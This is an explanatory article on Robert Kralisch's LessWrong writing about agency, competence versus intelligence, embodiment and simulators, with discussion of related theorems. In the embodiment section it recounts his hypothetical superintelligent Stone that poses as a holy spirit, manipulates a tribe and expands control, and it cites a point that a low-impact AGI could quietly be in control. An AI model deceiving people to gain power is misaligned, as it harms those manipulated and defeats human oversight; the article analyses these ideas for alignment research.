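# Robert Kralisch's LessWrong writing on agency, intelligence and simulators

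## Kralisch, agent foundations and the posts

Robert Kralisch is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Between 2021 and 2024 he wrote a small set of conceptual posts on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. He asks what intelligence is and how it differs from the ability to get things done, where an agent's body ends, how language models relate to agents, and how to build a mind whose reasoning people can inspect. The posts are informal and drew few votes and comments.

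Kralisch told Will Petillo in an interview that he became interested in AI safety in 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out. He started a degree in computer science, dropped out, and later studied cognitive science, but found his courses too far from the problems he was reading about and continued studying mostly on his own. He had been an independent researcher for two years at the time of the interview. He also helps organise AI Safety Camp, where teams of newcomers and more experienced people work on research projects.

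In his LessWrong profile, Kralisch names three things he wants to contribute to: conceptual clarity about words like agency, intelligence and embodiment; the search for cognitive architectures (designs for how the parts of a mind fit together) that are easier to interpret from the start; and simulator theory, an account of what language models are. He also gives the concrete goal of working out how to design a powerful agent that does not become a "Superoptimiser in the limit". In the interview, he uses "super-optimizer" for the older picture of dangerous AI, a system that pursues its objective so hard that researchers had to ask how to aim it and how to hold it back. "In the limit" means as its abilities keep growing, so it would not be enough for the agent to behave moderately at its present level of ability.

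A comment he made on the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement, suggests why he finds this difficult. Kralisch argues there that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that wanted to prevent wars while disturbing world politics as little as possible could plausibly do so, because unlike ordinary technology it could steer towards smaller changes that still meet the objective. But he adds that an AGI with very little visible impact might still be effectively in control. If he is right on both counts, people cannot tell whether a system is safe by watching for large effects, and they need a better idea of what to look for.

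### Agent foundations and deconfusion

Kralisch told Petillo that he works mostly within agent foundations. This is theoretical research on what agents, goals, beliefs and optimisation are, intended as groundwork for aligning AI. An agent is roughly anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Typical questions are how an agent should reason about facts it has no time to compute, or when it has good reason to trust a successor smarter than itself.

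Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, thinks many people do not "get" the field partly because it looks odd from outside. It studies a real phenomenon, but its methods are almost entirely mathematical or philosophical. An agent might be made of neurons or silicon, so researchers hope to study agency without experimenting on any particular agent. They are also still unsure which mathematical objects to study.

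Agent-foundations researchers are therefore interested in deconfusion, work that aims to make a muddled concept clear enough to ask precise questions with it. According to *Deconfusion*, an introductory page on the subject, these researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have provable properties. They have not yet managed to define these objects, which they attribute to their own confusion. They also tend to believe that robust practical solutions will require clearer concepts first.

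An unclear concept could get in the way if, for example, a company wants to check that its new model has no goals of its own, because the company needs a criterion for having a goal. Kralisch ran into this problem in his first LessWrong post, *Commentary on "AGI Safety From First Principles"*, from October 2021. He believes that any behaviour counts as goal-directed in some context. If so, every system would pass a purely behavioural test for having goals. He therefore requires that the system contain an internal representation of the goal. Such a system can work out a new route when something interrupts it, which it couldn't do without representing where it is going. This criterion is usable in principle, but the difficulty is then deciding what counts as a representation. Kralisch grants in the same post that the term "explicit representation" is tricky, since a representation may be spread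 over a large space and overlap with others.

He told Petillo that in many discussions of AI safety he was unsure whether people were talking about the same thing. He wants a clear vocabulary first, then precise questions, then falsifiable statements and a decision about where to focus empirical research. That order is open to doubt, since physicists clarified the concept of temperature partly by building thermometers and arguing over the readings, and a concept of agency may need something similar. Another objection is that foundational work could prove as useful as calculus and still arrive too late. Kralisch does combine theory with testing in *AISC 2023, Progress Report for March* (2023), written with a team at AI Safety Camp. It describes a cycle in which conceptual work shapes a design, the design yields predictions, and researchers test those predictions and use the results to revise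 the theory.

### Embedded agents

An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on, and is smaller and simpler than that environment. The standard account, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), contrasts it with traditional models of rational action, in which the agent stands outside its world, like someone solving a maze printed on paper. The solver can see the whole maze and knows what effect each pencil stroke will have.

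*Embedded Agency* surveys the obstacles an agent faces when it is part of its environment. The environment can't be treated as a function that takes in an action and returns a result, the agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world, and the agent has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change and work against each other. A driver in a traffic jam faces everyday versions of all three. Her car is part of the jam, and if she turns into a side street, she slows it down for whoever comes next. She can't hold the whole city in her head, especially when other drivers are guessing what people like her will do. The brain that plans her route is getting tired, and part of her would rather stop for coffee.

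LessWrong's *Embedded Agency* page adds that such an agent is made of parts that are not themselves agents, such as atoms or bits. The page lists Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, among the theories that tacitly separate the agent from the things it has beliefs about.

Kralisch also often uses the word "embodied", which is easy to confuse with "embedded". Embodiment concerns the particular sensors and actuators through which an agent interacts with the world. An agent can be embedded without having a body in the usual sense.

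Kralisch mainly takes one problem from this literature. A mind smaller than its world must leave most of that world out, so it needs some way of choosing what to model and in how much detail. He approaches this problem through prediction in *How are Simulators and Agents related*, through the boundaries between concepts in *Referential Containment*, and through the design of a whole agent in *The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture*.

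### Simulators, simulacra and Markov blankets

A simulator is a system that uses learned rules to move a scene forward. This use of the term comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer janus, in which the simulator is the language model itself. A GPT model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model stays the same while the situation in the text changes, much as the laws of physics stay the same while the weather changes. Kralisch also applies the word to the predictive machinery that he thinks most agents in nature have.

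A simulacrum is anything a simulator simulates, such as a character, a place or an object. If a user asks a language model to continue a story about a burglar in a museum, both the burglar and the museum are simulacra. The burglar has goals and the museum has none, and the model need not share the burglar's goals. Janus introduced the terms "simulator" and "simulacrum" because GPT does not seem to be an agent overall, even though a suitable prompt can make it behave in goal-directed ways. Having separate terms lets people ask whether the model has goals and whether the character does, and the answers may differ.

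A Markov blanket is the set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings, so that each affects the other only through it. The idea comes from statistics. Write *I* for the states inside the system, *E* for those outside and *B* for the blanket. Then *B* is a Markov blanket if

p(*I*, *E* | *B*) = p(*I* | *B*) · p(*E* | *B*).

This means that someone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside, or vice versa. People often illustrate this with a cell, where outside events affect the inner chemistry through the membrane. Kralisch uses the term more loosely. In *Extended Embodiment* he describes the blanket as an agent's surfaces for perceiving and acting on the world, and supposes that an agent can extend it. In his post on simulators he says that agents must maintain their blankets over time to remain agents. In the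 equation, by contrast, the blanket is a set of variables in someone's model of a system, and a different model may give a different blanket. Since Kralisch does no calculations with the term, the safest reading of his "markov blanket" is "the working boundary of the agent".

### The posts

In his 2021 commentary, Kralisch quotes passages from a long essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo and replies to each in turn. Ngo is concerned that people might build autonomous agents that are far more intelligent than humans and have goals that conflict with human ones. Kralisch warns that his commentary is not a balanced review, because he agrees with much of the essay but focuses on the disagreements.

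Kralisch accepts that a superintelligence could exist without being an agent, but expects agents to come first because developing them looks more efficient. He also doubts that a non-agent would stay one for long. If a mediocre AI that plays the stock market could ask a superintelligent question-answering system how to maximise profit, the two together would act as a superintelligent agent, although neither was one alone. This only works if the question-answering system can handle questions about the results of long-term action. Kralisch thinks it could, since answering them amounts to planning on someone else's behalf. He also worries that less agentic systems might be harder to understand, because researchers can use a system's objective to interpret its internal representations. That is a guess, but it helps to explain why he later designed an agent when he wanted an interpretable system.

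Four team posts followed in 2023, when Kralisch was research lead of a five-person group at AI Safety Camp. They are the March progress report and a series that includes *Inherently Interpretable Architectures*. The series also covers "positive attractors", features that would help a mind resist undesirable change.

On 29 April 2024, Kralisch published five drafts between 00:12 and 00:48 UTC. The first was *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, and the other four are the posts already mentioned on concept boundaries, embodiment, simulators and architecture. In July he added *Research Discussion on PSCA with Claude Sonnet 3.5*, a conversation with an Anthropic language model about the architecture.

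The points below are LessWrong's sum of readers' weighted votes, as they stood on Kralisch's profile on 9 May 2026.

| Date | Post | Subject | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Oct 2021 | *Commentary on "AGI Safety From First Principles"* | Replies to Richard Ngo | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 | Four team posts | Interpretable architectures, positive attractors | Not on his profile | Not on his profile |
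| 29 Apr 2024 | *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* | Intelligence and the ability to achieve goals | 23 | 7 |
| 29 Apr 2024 | *Referential Containment* | Boundaries between concepts | 2 | 4 |
| 29 Apr 2024 | *Extended Embodiment* | How far an agent's body reaches | 8 | 1 |
| 29 Apr 2024 | *How are Simulators and Agents related* | Why each may give rise to the other | 6 | 0 |
| 29 Apr 2024 | *The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture* | Design for an interpretable agent | 14 | 4 |
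| 24 Jul 2024 | *Research Discussion on PSCA with Claude Sonnet 3.5* | Dialogue about that design | −2 | 0 |

These numbers are low even for a specialised subject. On the same day as the five drafts, Altair posted an essay on formalising the structure of agents, which has 55 points on LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page. The most popular posts there have more than 200. The comment counts also overstate outside interest, since at least three of the seven comments under the post on competence are Kralisch's own replies. A post with two points may still be right, but the low counts mean that hardly anyone has tested these arguments in public.

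As of May 2026, Kralisch's LessWrong profile showed no conceptual posts since July 2024. His other posts there announce AI Safety Camp events, invite people to lead projects at the camp, or ask for money to run it. One of them, a December 2024 case for funding the camp, has 60 points. His list of posts on the EA Forum was empty in June 2026.

Kralisch put out the five drafts together because, he writes at the top of *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, he struggles with publishing. He describes them as "hopefully relatively refined". He deliberately left the architecture post unpolished to get around what he calls his publishing anxieties, and he tried the dialogue with Claude because it might be an easy way to share more of his thinking. One reader congratulated him on publishing rather than polishing.

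The posts' publication dates are a poor guide to the age of their ideas. The second half of the post on competence repeats, almost word for word, an essay from the March 2023 progress report, where Kralisch had marked it as work in progress. The architecture was already the subject of the 2023 team project. Kralisch also says that the two halves of the competence post overlap and that he has not yet merged them, so small differences in wording between them probably don't mean he changed his mind.

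Kralisch's confidence varies from draft to draft. He presents the competence post as most of his current thinking on the subject and defends it in the comments. He calls *Referential Containment* "just a bunch of intuitions", and says he has no idea whether the link between simulators and agents is true. In *Extended Embodiment* he puts off a full formalisation because he has more literature to read and does not want to give an illusion of precision. It would be unfair to judge the weaker drafts as finished theories. They cite few sources because Kralisch likes to work things out for himself first, not because he thinks his ideas are original. He expects that plenty of accounts of his problem about concepts already exist.

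## What he means by competence, intelligence and embodiment

In *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, Kralisch begins his account of intelligence by arguing that a well-known definition of it better describes general competence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what definitions by psychologists and others had in common, and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Most agents can achieve far fewer goals if they lose their legs, even if they think exactly as before, but Kralisch doesn't believe this makes them less intelligent.

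Kralisch defines competence as the ability to achieve goals in an environment, whatever the source of that ability. Achieving a goal means bringing the environment into a state that it would usually not have reached by default. How well an agent can do this depends on its sensors, actuators, processing speed and data storage as well as on how it thinks. He wants to study these factors separately, so that people can ask what would happen if an agent's processing speed doubled and nothing else changed. He also imagines an agent with direct control over every part of its environment. It could put the environment into whatever state it wanted without needing to perceive anything.

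He uses the distinction to argue against the idea that companies are already superintelligent agents and therefore useful models for how to align a superintelligence. Companies can be more competent than individuals in many domains, but they also interact with the world very differently. A bakery chain sells more bread than the best baker in town, but much of the difference comes from its ovens and shops. This weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it, because a company can also divide a research problem among fifty specialists, which looks more like a gain in thinking.

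### Does the objection reach the formula?

Legg and Hutter also turned their definition into a formula, which Kralisch does not discuss:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

- Υ(*π*) is the "universal intelligence" of the agent *π*.
- *π* is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
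- *μ* is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
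- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter regard this preference as part of intelligent behaviour. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and performance but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

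Removing an agent's legs need not change Υ. The agent in the formula is only a rule for choosing signals, so it is natural to count its body as part of the environment. Suppose a robot sends the signal "forward" and its legs carry it a metre. Without the legs, the same signal produces no movement. Removing them changes the environment *μ* but not the agent *π*, and Υ already sums over both environments. On this reading, Kralisch's objection applies to the informal definition but not to the formula.

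The objection comes back if *π* covers everything inside the robot's casing, motors included. Removing a motor then changes what the agent can output, and Υ may fall. The formula works with either boundary and doesn't specify which to use. Υ also can't be computed exactly, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. In practice people judge a particular agent in a particular body, and Kralisch's warning matters for those judgments.

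The formula does not separate an agent's knowledge from its ability to learn. Legg and Hutter intend this, since they treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, such as reasoning and planning. Still, agents that learn tend to score well. Legg and Hutter compare the chess computer Deep Blue with a very simple agent that keeps a table of its observations and actions and the rewards that followed. The simple agent takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It has the higher Υ because it can pick up basic regularities in many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. When they ask whether a child is as intelligent as an adult, they even credit experience, rather than intelligence, for the ability to solve a hard problem immediately, which is close to Kralisch's view.

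### Lookup tables, models and learning

Kralisch describes cognition as the translation of an agent's observations into actions, and divides it into levels. Level 1 resembles a lookup table, connecting observations directly to actions. Level 2, which he calls Understanding, is a model or combination of models that computes an action from observations and perhaps memories or current preferences. Level 3, which he calls Intelligence, is any process that changes level 2, or level 3 itself, according to some measure of improvement. It creates and updates the agent's models, mainly by reducing prediction errors.

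A reader of *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* gave an example that helps distinguish the levels. A hunter-gatherer sees fruit high in a tree. She usually climbs up and shakes the branches, but this tree has thorns. She works out that she can take a long branch from another tree and knock the fruit down.

If she had only level 1, she would climb into the thorns when she saw fruit, or not respond at all. At level 2, she has models of thorns, branches and falling objects, and she can combine them to find the plan before she moves. If she stores the result, she may look for a branch as soon as she sees another thorny tree, and the plan has become a level 1 habit. At level 3, she revises models that turn out to be wrong. For example, if she hits the fruit hard, expecting it to fall, and it stays put because this species has tough stems, she revises what she believes about fruit.

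The reader had placed the discovery of the long branch at level 3, as problem-solving, which is perhaps what people most often mean by intelligence. Kralisch replied that level 2 could be enough, because someone whose notion of knocking down loose objects is already general enough can solve a new problem without changing any of her models. He said he would revise the post to make this clearer, and thought it might need a measure of how flexibly an agent can combine its models.

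His reply makes level 3 harder to detect. Kralisch writes that an observer can infer level 3 from behaviour only by putting an agent in novel circumstances, but if level 2 can also handle novelty, success there doesn't show which level produced it. Even if the hunter-gatherer does better at the next tree with tough stems, she might have the same models and one more memory, and Kralisch allows level 2 to use memories. He admits that the boundary between Understanding and Intelligence is somewhat ambiguous. An agent's existing understanding might already include behaviour that leads it to improve itself.

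The distinction explains why he calls intelligence an indirect contributor to competence. With a given body, what the hunter-gatherer can do on a particular afternoon depends mostly on the models she already has. If those models are accurate and nothing unusual happens, she would do just as well without level 3, but she would need it to adjust if she went blind in one eye. An indirect contribution can still be large, since much of what she can do comes from learning over her childhood.

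Kralisch suggests that some readers may prefer to call level 2 "crystallized intelligence" and level 3 "fluid intelligence". The psychologist Cattell used "crystallized" for acquired knowledge and abilities, and "fluid" for a general, flexible ability to deal with problems. But Kralisch puts improvising with a branch at level 2, and that sounds like fluid intelligence in Cattell's sense, so the borrowed terms may cause the kind of confusion he wants to avoid.

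Level 4 updates the learning process itself. Kralisch calls it crucial for efficiency but says he isn't sure how to discuss it, because it is "quite exfohazardous", meaning that spreading ideas about it could do harm. In the comments, he says he thinks one main purpose of such meta-learning is to turn a general learner into a more specialised one, by biasing it towards the kinds of hypotheses that work in its surroundings. He is unsure whether learning how to divide thinking time between parts of a strategy game belongs to level 3 or level 4.

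### Learning with frozen weights

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed while people use the model. In *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, Kralisch concludes that most AI systems of the time used only levels 1 and 2. He thinks developers mostly avoid further learning because a poor level 3 can damage a well-developed level 2. But he adds that a language model may functionally have some limited level 3 ability, because it generates part of the text it later reads. An agent can sometimes become more competent by changing its environment instead of its models.

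Suppose a user explains an invented card game to a chatbot. The chatbot plays a bad round, writes down what went wrong and plays the next round better. In a new conversation without those notes, the improvement is gone.

Kralisch described this to Petillo as a difference between the model and the character it simulates. The model cannot learn during the conversation, but the character can, and may go beyond what the model learned in training. Once a thought has been worked out in the text, all later text can draw on it.

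Whether this counts as level 3 depends on how strictly one reads the definition. If level 3 must change the algorithm that turns observations into actions, a model with frozen weights does not have it, and the conversation is only a memory for level 2 to use. If having the same effect as changing the algorithm is enough, the model and its growing text together can have level 3. Kralisch's word "functionally" suggests the looser reading. But on that reading, the hunter-gatherer who merely remembers the tough stems should also count as having level 3, which changes where the line between the levels falls.

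Human culture is a larger case of competence growing through records. Kralisch told Petillo that people had "a sort of competency explosion" once they were smart enough to develop culture. They used oral tradition, and later writing, to keep useful knowledge and drop what was dated, so competence grew across generations much faster than evolution alone would have allowed.

### Objections to the terms

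The reader with the hunter-gatherer example liked the split between competence and intelligence but advised Kralisch not to call level 3 "intelligence". People use the word for any cognitive capacity, so using it for just one brings in the wrong intuitions. Kralisch replied that this was probably right and that he should avoid the term for now, though he hadn't found an alternative he liked. He kept using it in later comments. The advice seems sound, because by his definitions a clever solution to a new problem doesn't count as intelligence.

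Another reader suggested that existing terms might be enough. The reader proposed that intelligence is epistemic rationality (the ability to form accurate beliefs) and that competence is roughly instrumental rationality (skill at achieving one's goals). Someone with a weak will may be highly intelligent and still fail to do what would serve her goals. One can also imagine a system that only watches the world and forms excellent beliefs about it, with no wish or ability to change anything.

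Kralisch agreed that epistemic rationality matches his level 3 very well and that it can apply to systems that are not agents. He found instrumental rationality too narrow for competence because it leaves out the body. Epistemic rationality fits level 3 less closely than he allows, though, because the reader had defined it as the ability to obtain well-calibrated beliefs from experience, "or a good world model". Obtaining the beliefs is a level 3 process, but a good world model belongs to level 2, and an agent can keep one after it stops learning.

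The same reader wanted to treat generality as an axis separate from intelligence. On this view AlphaGo, which only plays Go, is highly intelligent but very narrow, while many animals are general but less intelligent. Making a model larger raises its intelligence without making it more general, whereas having more of Kralisch's levels might make a system more general. Kralisch answered that the generality of intelligence is conceptually fairly trivial. He argued that a general learner has to find rules that fit a sequence of observations and predict what comes next, that it can build any of these rules from a small set of basic functions, and that nearly all the difficulty comes from limited resources. This may be true of learning in principle, but it doesn't replace the reader's axis, because that axis is about what a system can actually do.

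Some of these ideas go back to Kralisch's 2021 reply to Richard Ngo, *Commentary on "AGI Safety From First Principles"*. He already describes general intelligence there as a kind of reconfiguration, in which a sufficiently flexible computational system encounters challenges and efficiently changes itself until it can deal with them. But he ties intelligence more closely to agency than he did later. He expects agents to reach superintelligence first, and he writes that an agent's initial goal structures its learning by determining which parts of the world it needs to understand.

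By the time Petillo interviewed him, Kralisch was willing to call language models pretty much fully general, although he saw no agent at the core of the base model. He still worried more about agents, because they explore and so seem more likely to acquire general understanding. He also seems to have warmed to architectures designed to be interpretable. In 2021 he thought they would "heavily inhibit competence, though perhaps not 'fatally'", and two years later he was leading a project to design one.

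### Intelligence without power

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and someone asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel decided that he had actually defined power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that power comes largely from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Richard Trevithick, for example, was intelligent enough to invent the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty.

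Patel concludes that training AI systems to be very good at tasks like coding does not make them correspondingly powerful. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and does not expect a single AI to outthink everyone. A reader on the EA Forum replied that thousands of near-identical copies of a very capable AI could pursue their goals together, and that an AI could in principle combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill.

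In Kralisch's terms, a president is competent partly because he can act through millions of other people. In *Extended Embodiment*, Kralisch imagines a superintelligent Stone that can perceive and talk but can't move. It can do little while it lies on a beach, but then a tribe finds it and it learns to play the part of a holy spirit. The tribe's members become its arms and legs, and its extra eyes and ears. It can even leave some of the thinking to them, by giving vague instructions and correctly expecting them to make the right decisions. Kralisch imagines it taking over other tribes and setting up institutions, and perhaps eventually replacing most humans with machines.

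The story shows how intelligence could lead to power, but it assumes the step that Patel doubts, since the Stone wins the tribe's trust almost at once. A real tribe might worship it or treat it as an ordinary stone.

### How far a body reaches

Kralisch asks whether, at the end of the story, the Stone still has only its small stone body or has a body as large as the planet. The Stone arguably acts only through its voice, which is a narrow bottleneck. He asks why this bottleneck should mark the edge of its body when there are others between the tribe and its surroundings, and perhaps within the Stone's own mind.

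His provisional answer divides an agent's embodiment into sensors, actuators, cognition and automated regulators. An automated regulator is a process that an agent sets up or adapts in its surroundings to do a task with little supervision. For example, the Stone at first has to train tribe members itself, but later teachers and institutions train them. Such regulators might withstand outside disturbances, learn a little within their own task, and extend the boundary through which the agent perceives and acts.

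Territory can become part of the body in the same way. At first the Stone knows little beyond the edge of the village, but over time it has the forest mapped and sets up sustainable hunting and perhaps some farming, until the forest supplies what the Stone needs with few instructions. Kralisch calls this "captured territory". The Stone still has to arrange regular inspections, because its uncertainty about the forest grows again when nobody checks. For a particular problem, one can also define the body more narrowly, including only the relevant regulators or only those the agent is sufficiently certain about.

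These criteria don't settle whether the tribe is part of the Stone's body or the Stone is part of the tribe's. The villagers may have built the Stone a shrine and trained a priest to ask it about the weather, and from their perspective it is a regulator they set up for their own use. Kralisch mentions "overlapping extended embodiment", where several agents share a space and disagree about how to use it. But the claim that the Stone has captured the tribe also requires some account of who controls whom.

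The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a related argument in their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind". They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in a notebook. They argue that the notebook plays the role of memory, and so is part of his mind, because he always has it with him, can easily consult it and trusts what is written in it. The chatbot's notes on the card game are a similar case. Kralisch's test is different, because a regulator is useful precisely when the agent isn't attending to it. Otto has to open his notebook, whereas the Stone's forest should keep producing food while the Stone thinks about something else.

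In the only comment on *Extended Embodiment*, a reader asks what ChatGPT's body is. The candidates range from the software when it isn't running, through the processors and the data centre, to the staff and the supplies of power and water. Kralisch did not answer. His criterion seems to exclude the data centre as a regulator, because ChatGPT neither set it up nor altered it for its own use. But people don't set up their own hearts either, and a heart is clearly part of the body. The four parts need another rule for the things that keep an agent running.

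A more basic difficulty is that the two 2024 posts define embodiment differently. The argument about legs requires cognition and embodiment to be separate, so that one can change while the other stays the same. *Extended Embodiment* counts cognition as part of embodiment. Kralisch acknowledges the problem in a comment on *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, where he finds it hard to separate cognitive from noncognitive competence because an agent's body also carries out its thinking. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms, so one that loses an arm also loses some of its ability to think. He suggests separating what happens on the agent's boundary from what happens inside it, but expects feedback between the two to blur the distinction. For the argument about legs, it would help to use "interface" for the sensors and actuators alone, and to keep "embodiment" for the whole system.

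## How simulators and agents are related

In *How are Simulators and Agents related* (April 2024), Kralisch suspects that agents tend to develop simulators as part of their thinking, and that simulators tend to produce agents. He argues for each claim separately, and the first is much better supported.

### Why agents would build simulators

An animal can't store a complete record of its forest, and it only deals with a small part of the forest at a time. That part usually changes gradually, but can change suddenly when a predator turns up. Kralisch thinks simulation suits this problem well. The animal's brain loads the current scene and applies learned rules to work out what is likely to happen next, with more detail where the outcome matters to the animal. Some rules cover small things, such as thin branches breaking underfoot, and others cover whole situations, such as predators chasing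 prey.

He borrows an example from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber to show how much storage this saves. Someone who wants to compress a video of a falling apple could keep just the first frame and the strength of gravity, and later recreate something close to the original. This requires a simulator, which takes time to run. Kralisch therefore limits the argument to agents whose storage is more limited than their processing. A hare with a fox two metres behind it may be more limited by processing time, so a stored reflex might serve it better.

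His other argument concerns regulation, which means keeping something steady despite disturbances. An agent must regulate at least its own boundary, and Kralisch argues that good regulation requires a causal model of whatever interacts with the thing being regulated. Since a full model is unattainable, he thinks the best option is a simulation whose level of detail depends on relevance.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

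The link between regulation and models goes back to the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby (1970) proved in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They consider a system with a set of possible states *S*, a regulator with a set of responses *R*, and a set of outcomes *Z*. Each combination of state and response leads to one outcome. The regulator does its job best when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible:

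*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), summed over every outcome *z*.

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators follows a function *h*: *S* → *R*, which gives one fixed response to each state.

To see why, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in a way that leads to outcome A and sometimes in a way that leads to outcome B. Using the response that leads to the more common outcome slightly more often would make the outcomes less spread out, so the regulator wasn't one of the best. In any given state, all the responses that a best regulator uses must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without doing any worse.

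Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function *h* of the system's states. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that *h* can be constant. For example, an overflow pipe can keep a full pond at the same level whatever the weather. The best response to any amount of rain is to leave the pipe open. By the theorem's standard, the pipe is a model of the rain, although nobody could learn anything about the rain by looking at it.

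Virgo, Biehl and colleagues published a version for agents with limited senses in 2025. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), they prove that an outside observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. Kralisch needs the agent itself to contain a simulator, which this result doesn't establish.

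### What general agents must have learned

The theorem that Richens and colleagues prove themselves comes closer. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state will lead to some other given state. Their agent accepts goals that consist of up to *n* steps. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Anyone who can set this agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate every *P* with an error of at most

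√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The method is to offer the agent a series of choices between goals. Suppose a robot is pushing a door that sticks, so only some pushes open it. The experimenter lets the robot choose between the goal of the door opening at most 10 times in the next 50 pushes and the goal of it opening more than 10 times. The experimenter then repeats the choice with 11, 12 and so on. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the number at which it switches from "more than" to "at most" shows roughly how often the door opens.

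If *P* is one half and the agent is perfect (*δ* = 0), the error is at most 0.1 with goals of 51 steps and at most 0.01 with goals of 5,001 steps. If the agent is half as successful as possible, the goals must be 101 steps long to keep the error within 0.1. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered world models still had low average errors.

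The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and requires the agent to be competent at far fewer goals. In the original paper, Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned a world model. This exception matters for Kralisch's claim that most agents in nature have a simulator, because many simple animals may be closer to such an agent than to the robot with the door. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and an animal that can look again has less need to predict.

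Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem doesn't show what an agent uses its world model for. The information could be spread through a large set of habits without the agent ever simulating how a scene would unfold. Their result also allows an agent to be badly wrong about rare events, whereas Kralisch would expect an animal to simulate a rare predator in detail. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) is closer to his view on this point, since it describes world models as capturing only the properties relevant to their purpose.

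### Why simulators would produce agents

Kralisch starts this half of his argument with simulators that serve an agent's needs, like the one in a brain. Many of an animal's hardest and most important predictions are about other animals, which have complicated inner states and act about as fast as it does. A simulator under pressure to make these predictions should become especially good at simulating agents. Language models are under similar pressure because people wrote the text they learn from, and even a sentence's style is a clue to its author.

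This is a good reason to expect a model trained on human writing to simulate agents. But these agents come from the data, and nothing would lead a model trained only on weather records to simulate anyone.

He then imagines a simulator that has no particular purpose and keeps applying its rules. He guesses that it will run until it gets stuck in an inert state or produces a pattern that stays complex over time, and he regards such patterns as a natural category for agents. Living things arose from physics in roughly this way. Kralisch told Petillo that something similar happens in text. When a character leaves a room, the story follows her and the room drops out of the story.

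Kralisch's argument is weakest where it moves from lasting patterns to agents. He mentions waves and whirlpools as patterns that last for a while. A whirlpool keeps its shape as water passes through it, but it isn't trying to do anything. Jupiter's Great Red Spot is a storm that has lasted for well over a century, and it is no more an agent than a whirlpool in a bath, so it wouldn't be enough for Kralisch to reply that whirlpools soon collapse while organisms maintain themselves. In 2021 he required a goal-directed system to contain a representation of its goal, and a pattern can last for a very long time without one.

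Organisms also needed more than rules applied repeatedly. They reproduced, and those that made better decisions tended to leave more offspring. Kralisch includes this selection in his account of how humans came about, but a language model continuing a story has no obvious equivalent.

The few observations of models left to run are mixed. Kralisch says that if a model simulates one coin toss after another, the results drift towards a fixed ratio such as 7 to 3, or towards heads every time, which looks like an inert state. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, two copies of the model left to talk to each other moved towards profuse gratitude and spiritual language. This pattern is stable and involves two characters, but it is hard to say what either is trying to achieve.

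### Simulators inside simulators

Kralisch concludes that simulators and agents are nested inside each other. Physics is the outermost simulator, and organisms are patterns within it. Some organisms have brains that simulate their surroundings and use the senses to correct the simulation. People are characters inside this simulation, because they only deal with the objects it presents. Redness, for example, belongs to the simulated apple and disappears if someone cuts the real apple into molecules. These characters run smaller simulations of what other people think and feel.

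From this he concludes that every agent must be embedded in some kind of simulator. If physics counts as a simulator, so is every stone, so this does little to distinguish agents from other things. Kralisch more usefully asks whether training has adapted a simulator to serve one of the agents it simulates. A brain's simulation serves one person, whereas a language model may simulate different characters in different conversations without being adapted to any of them.

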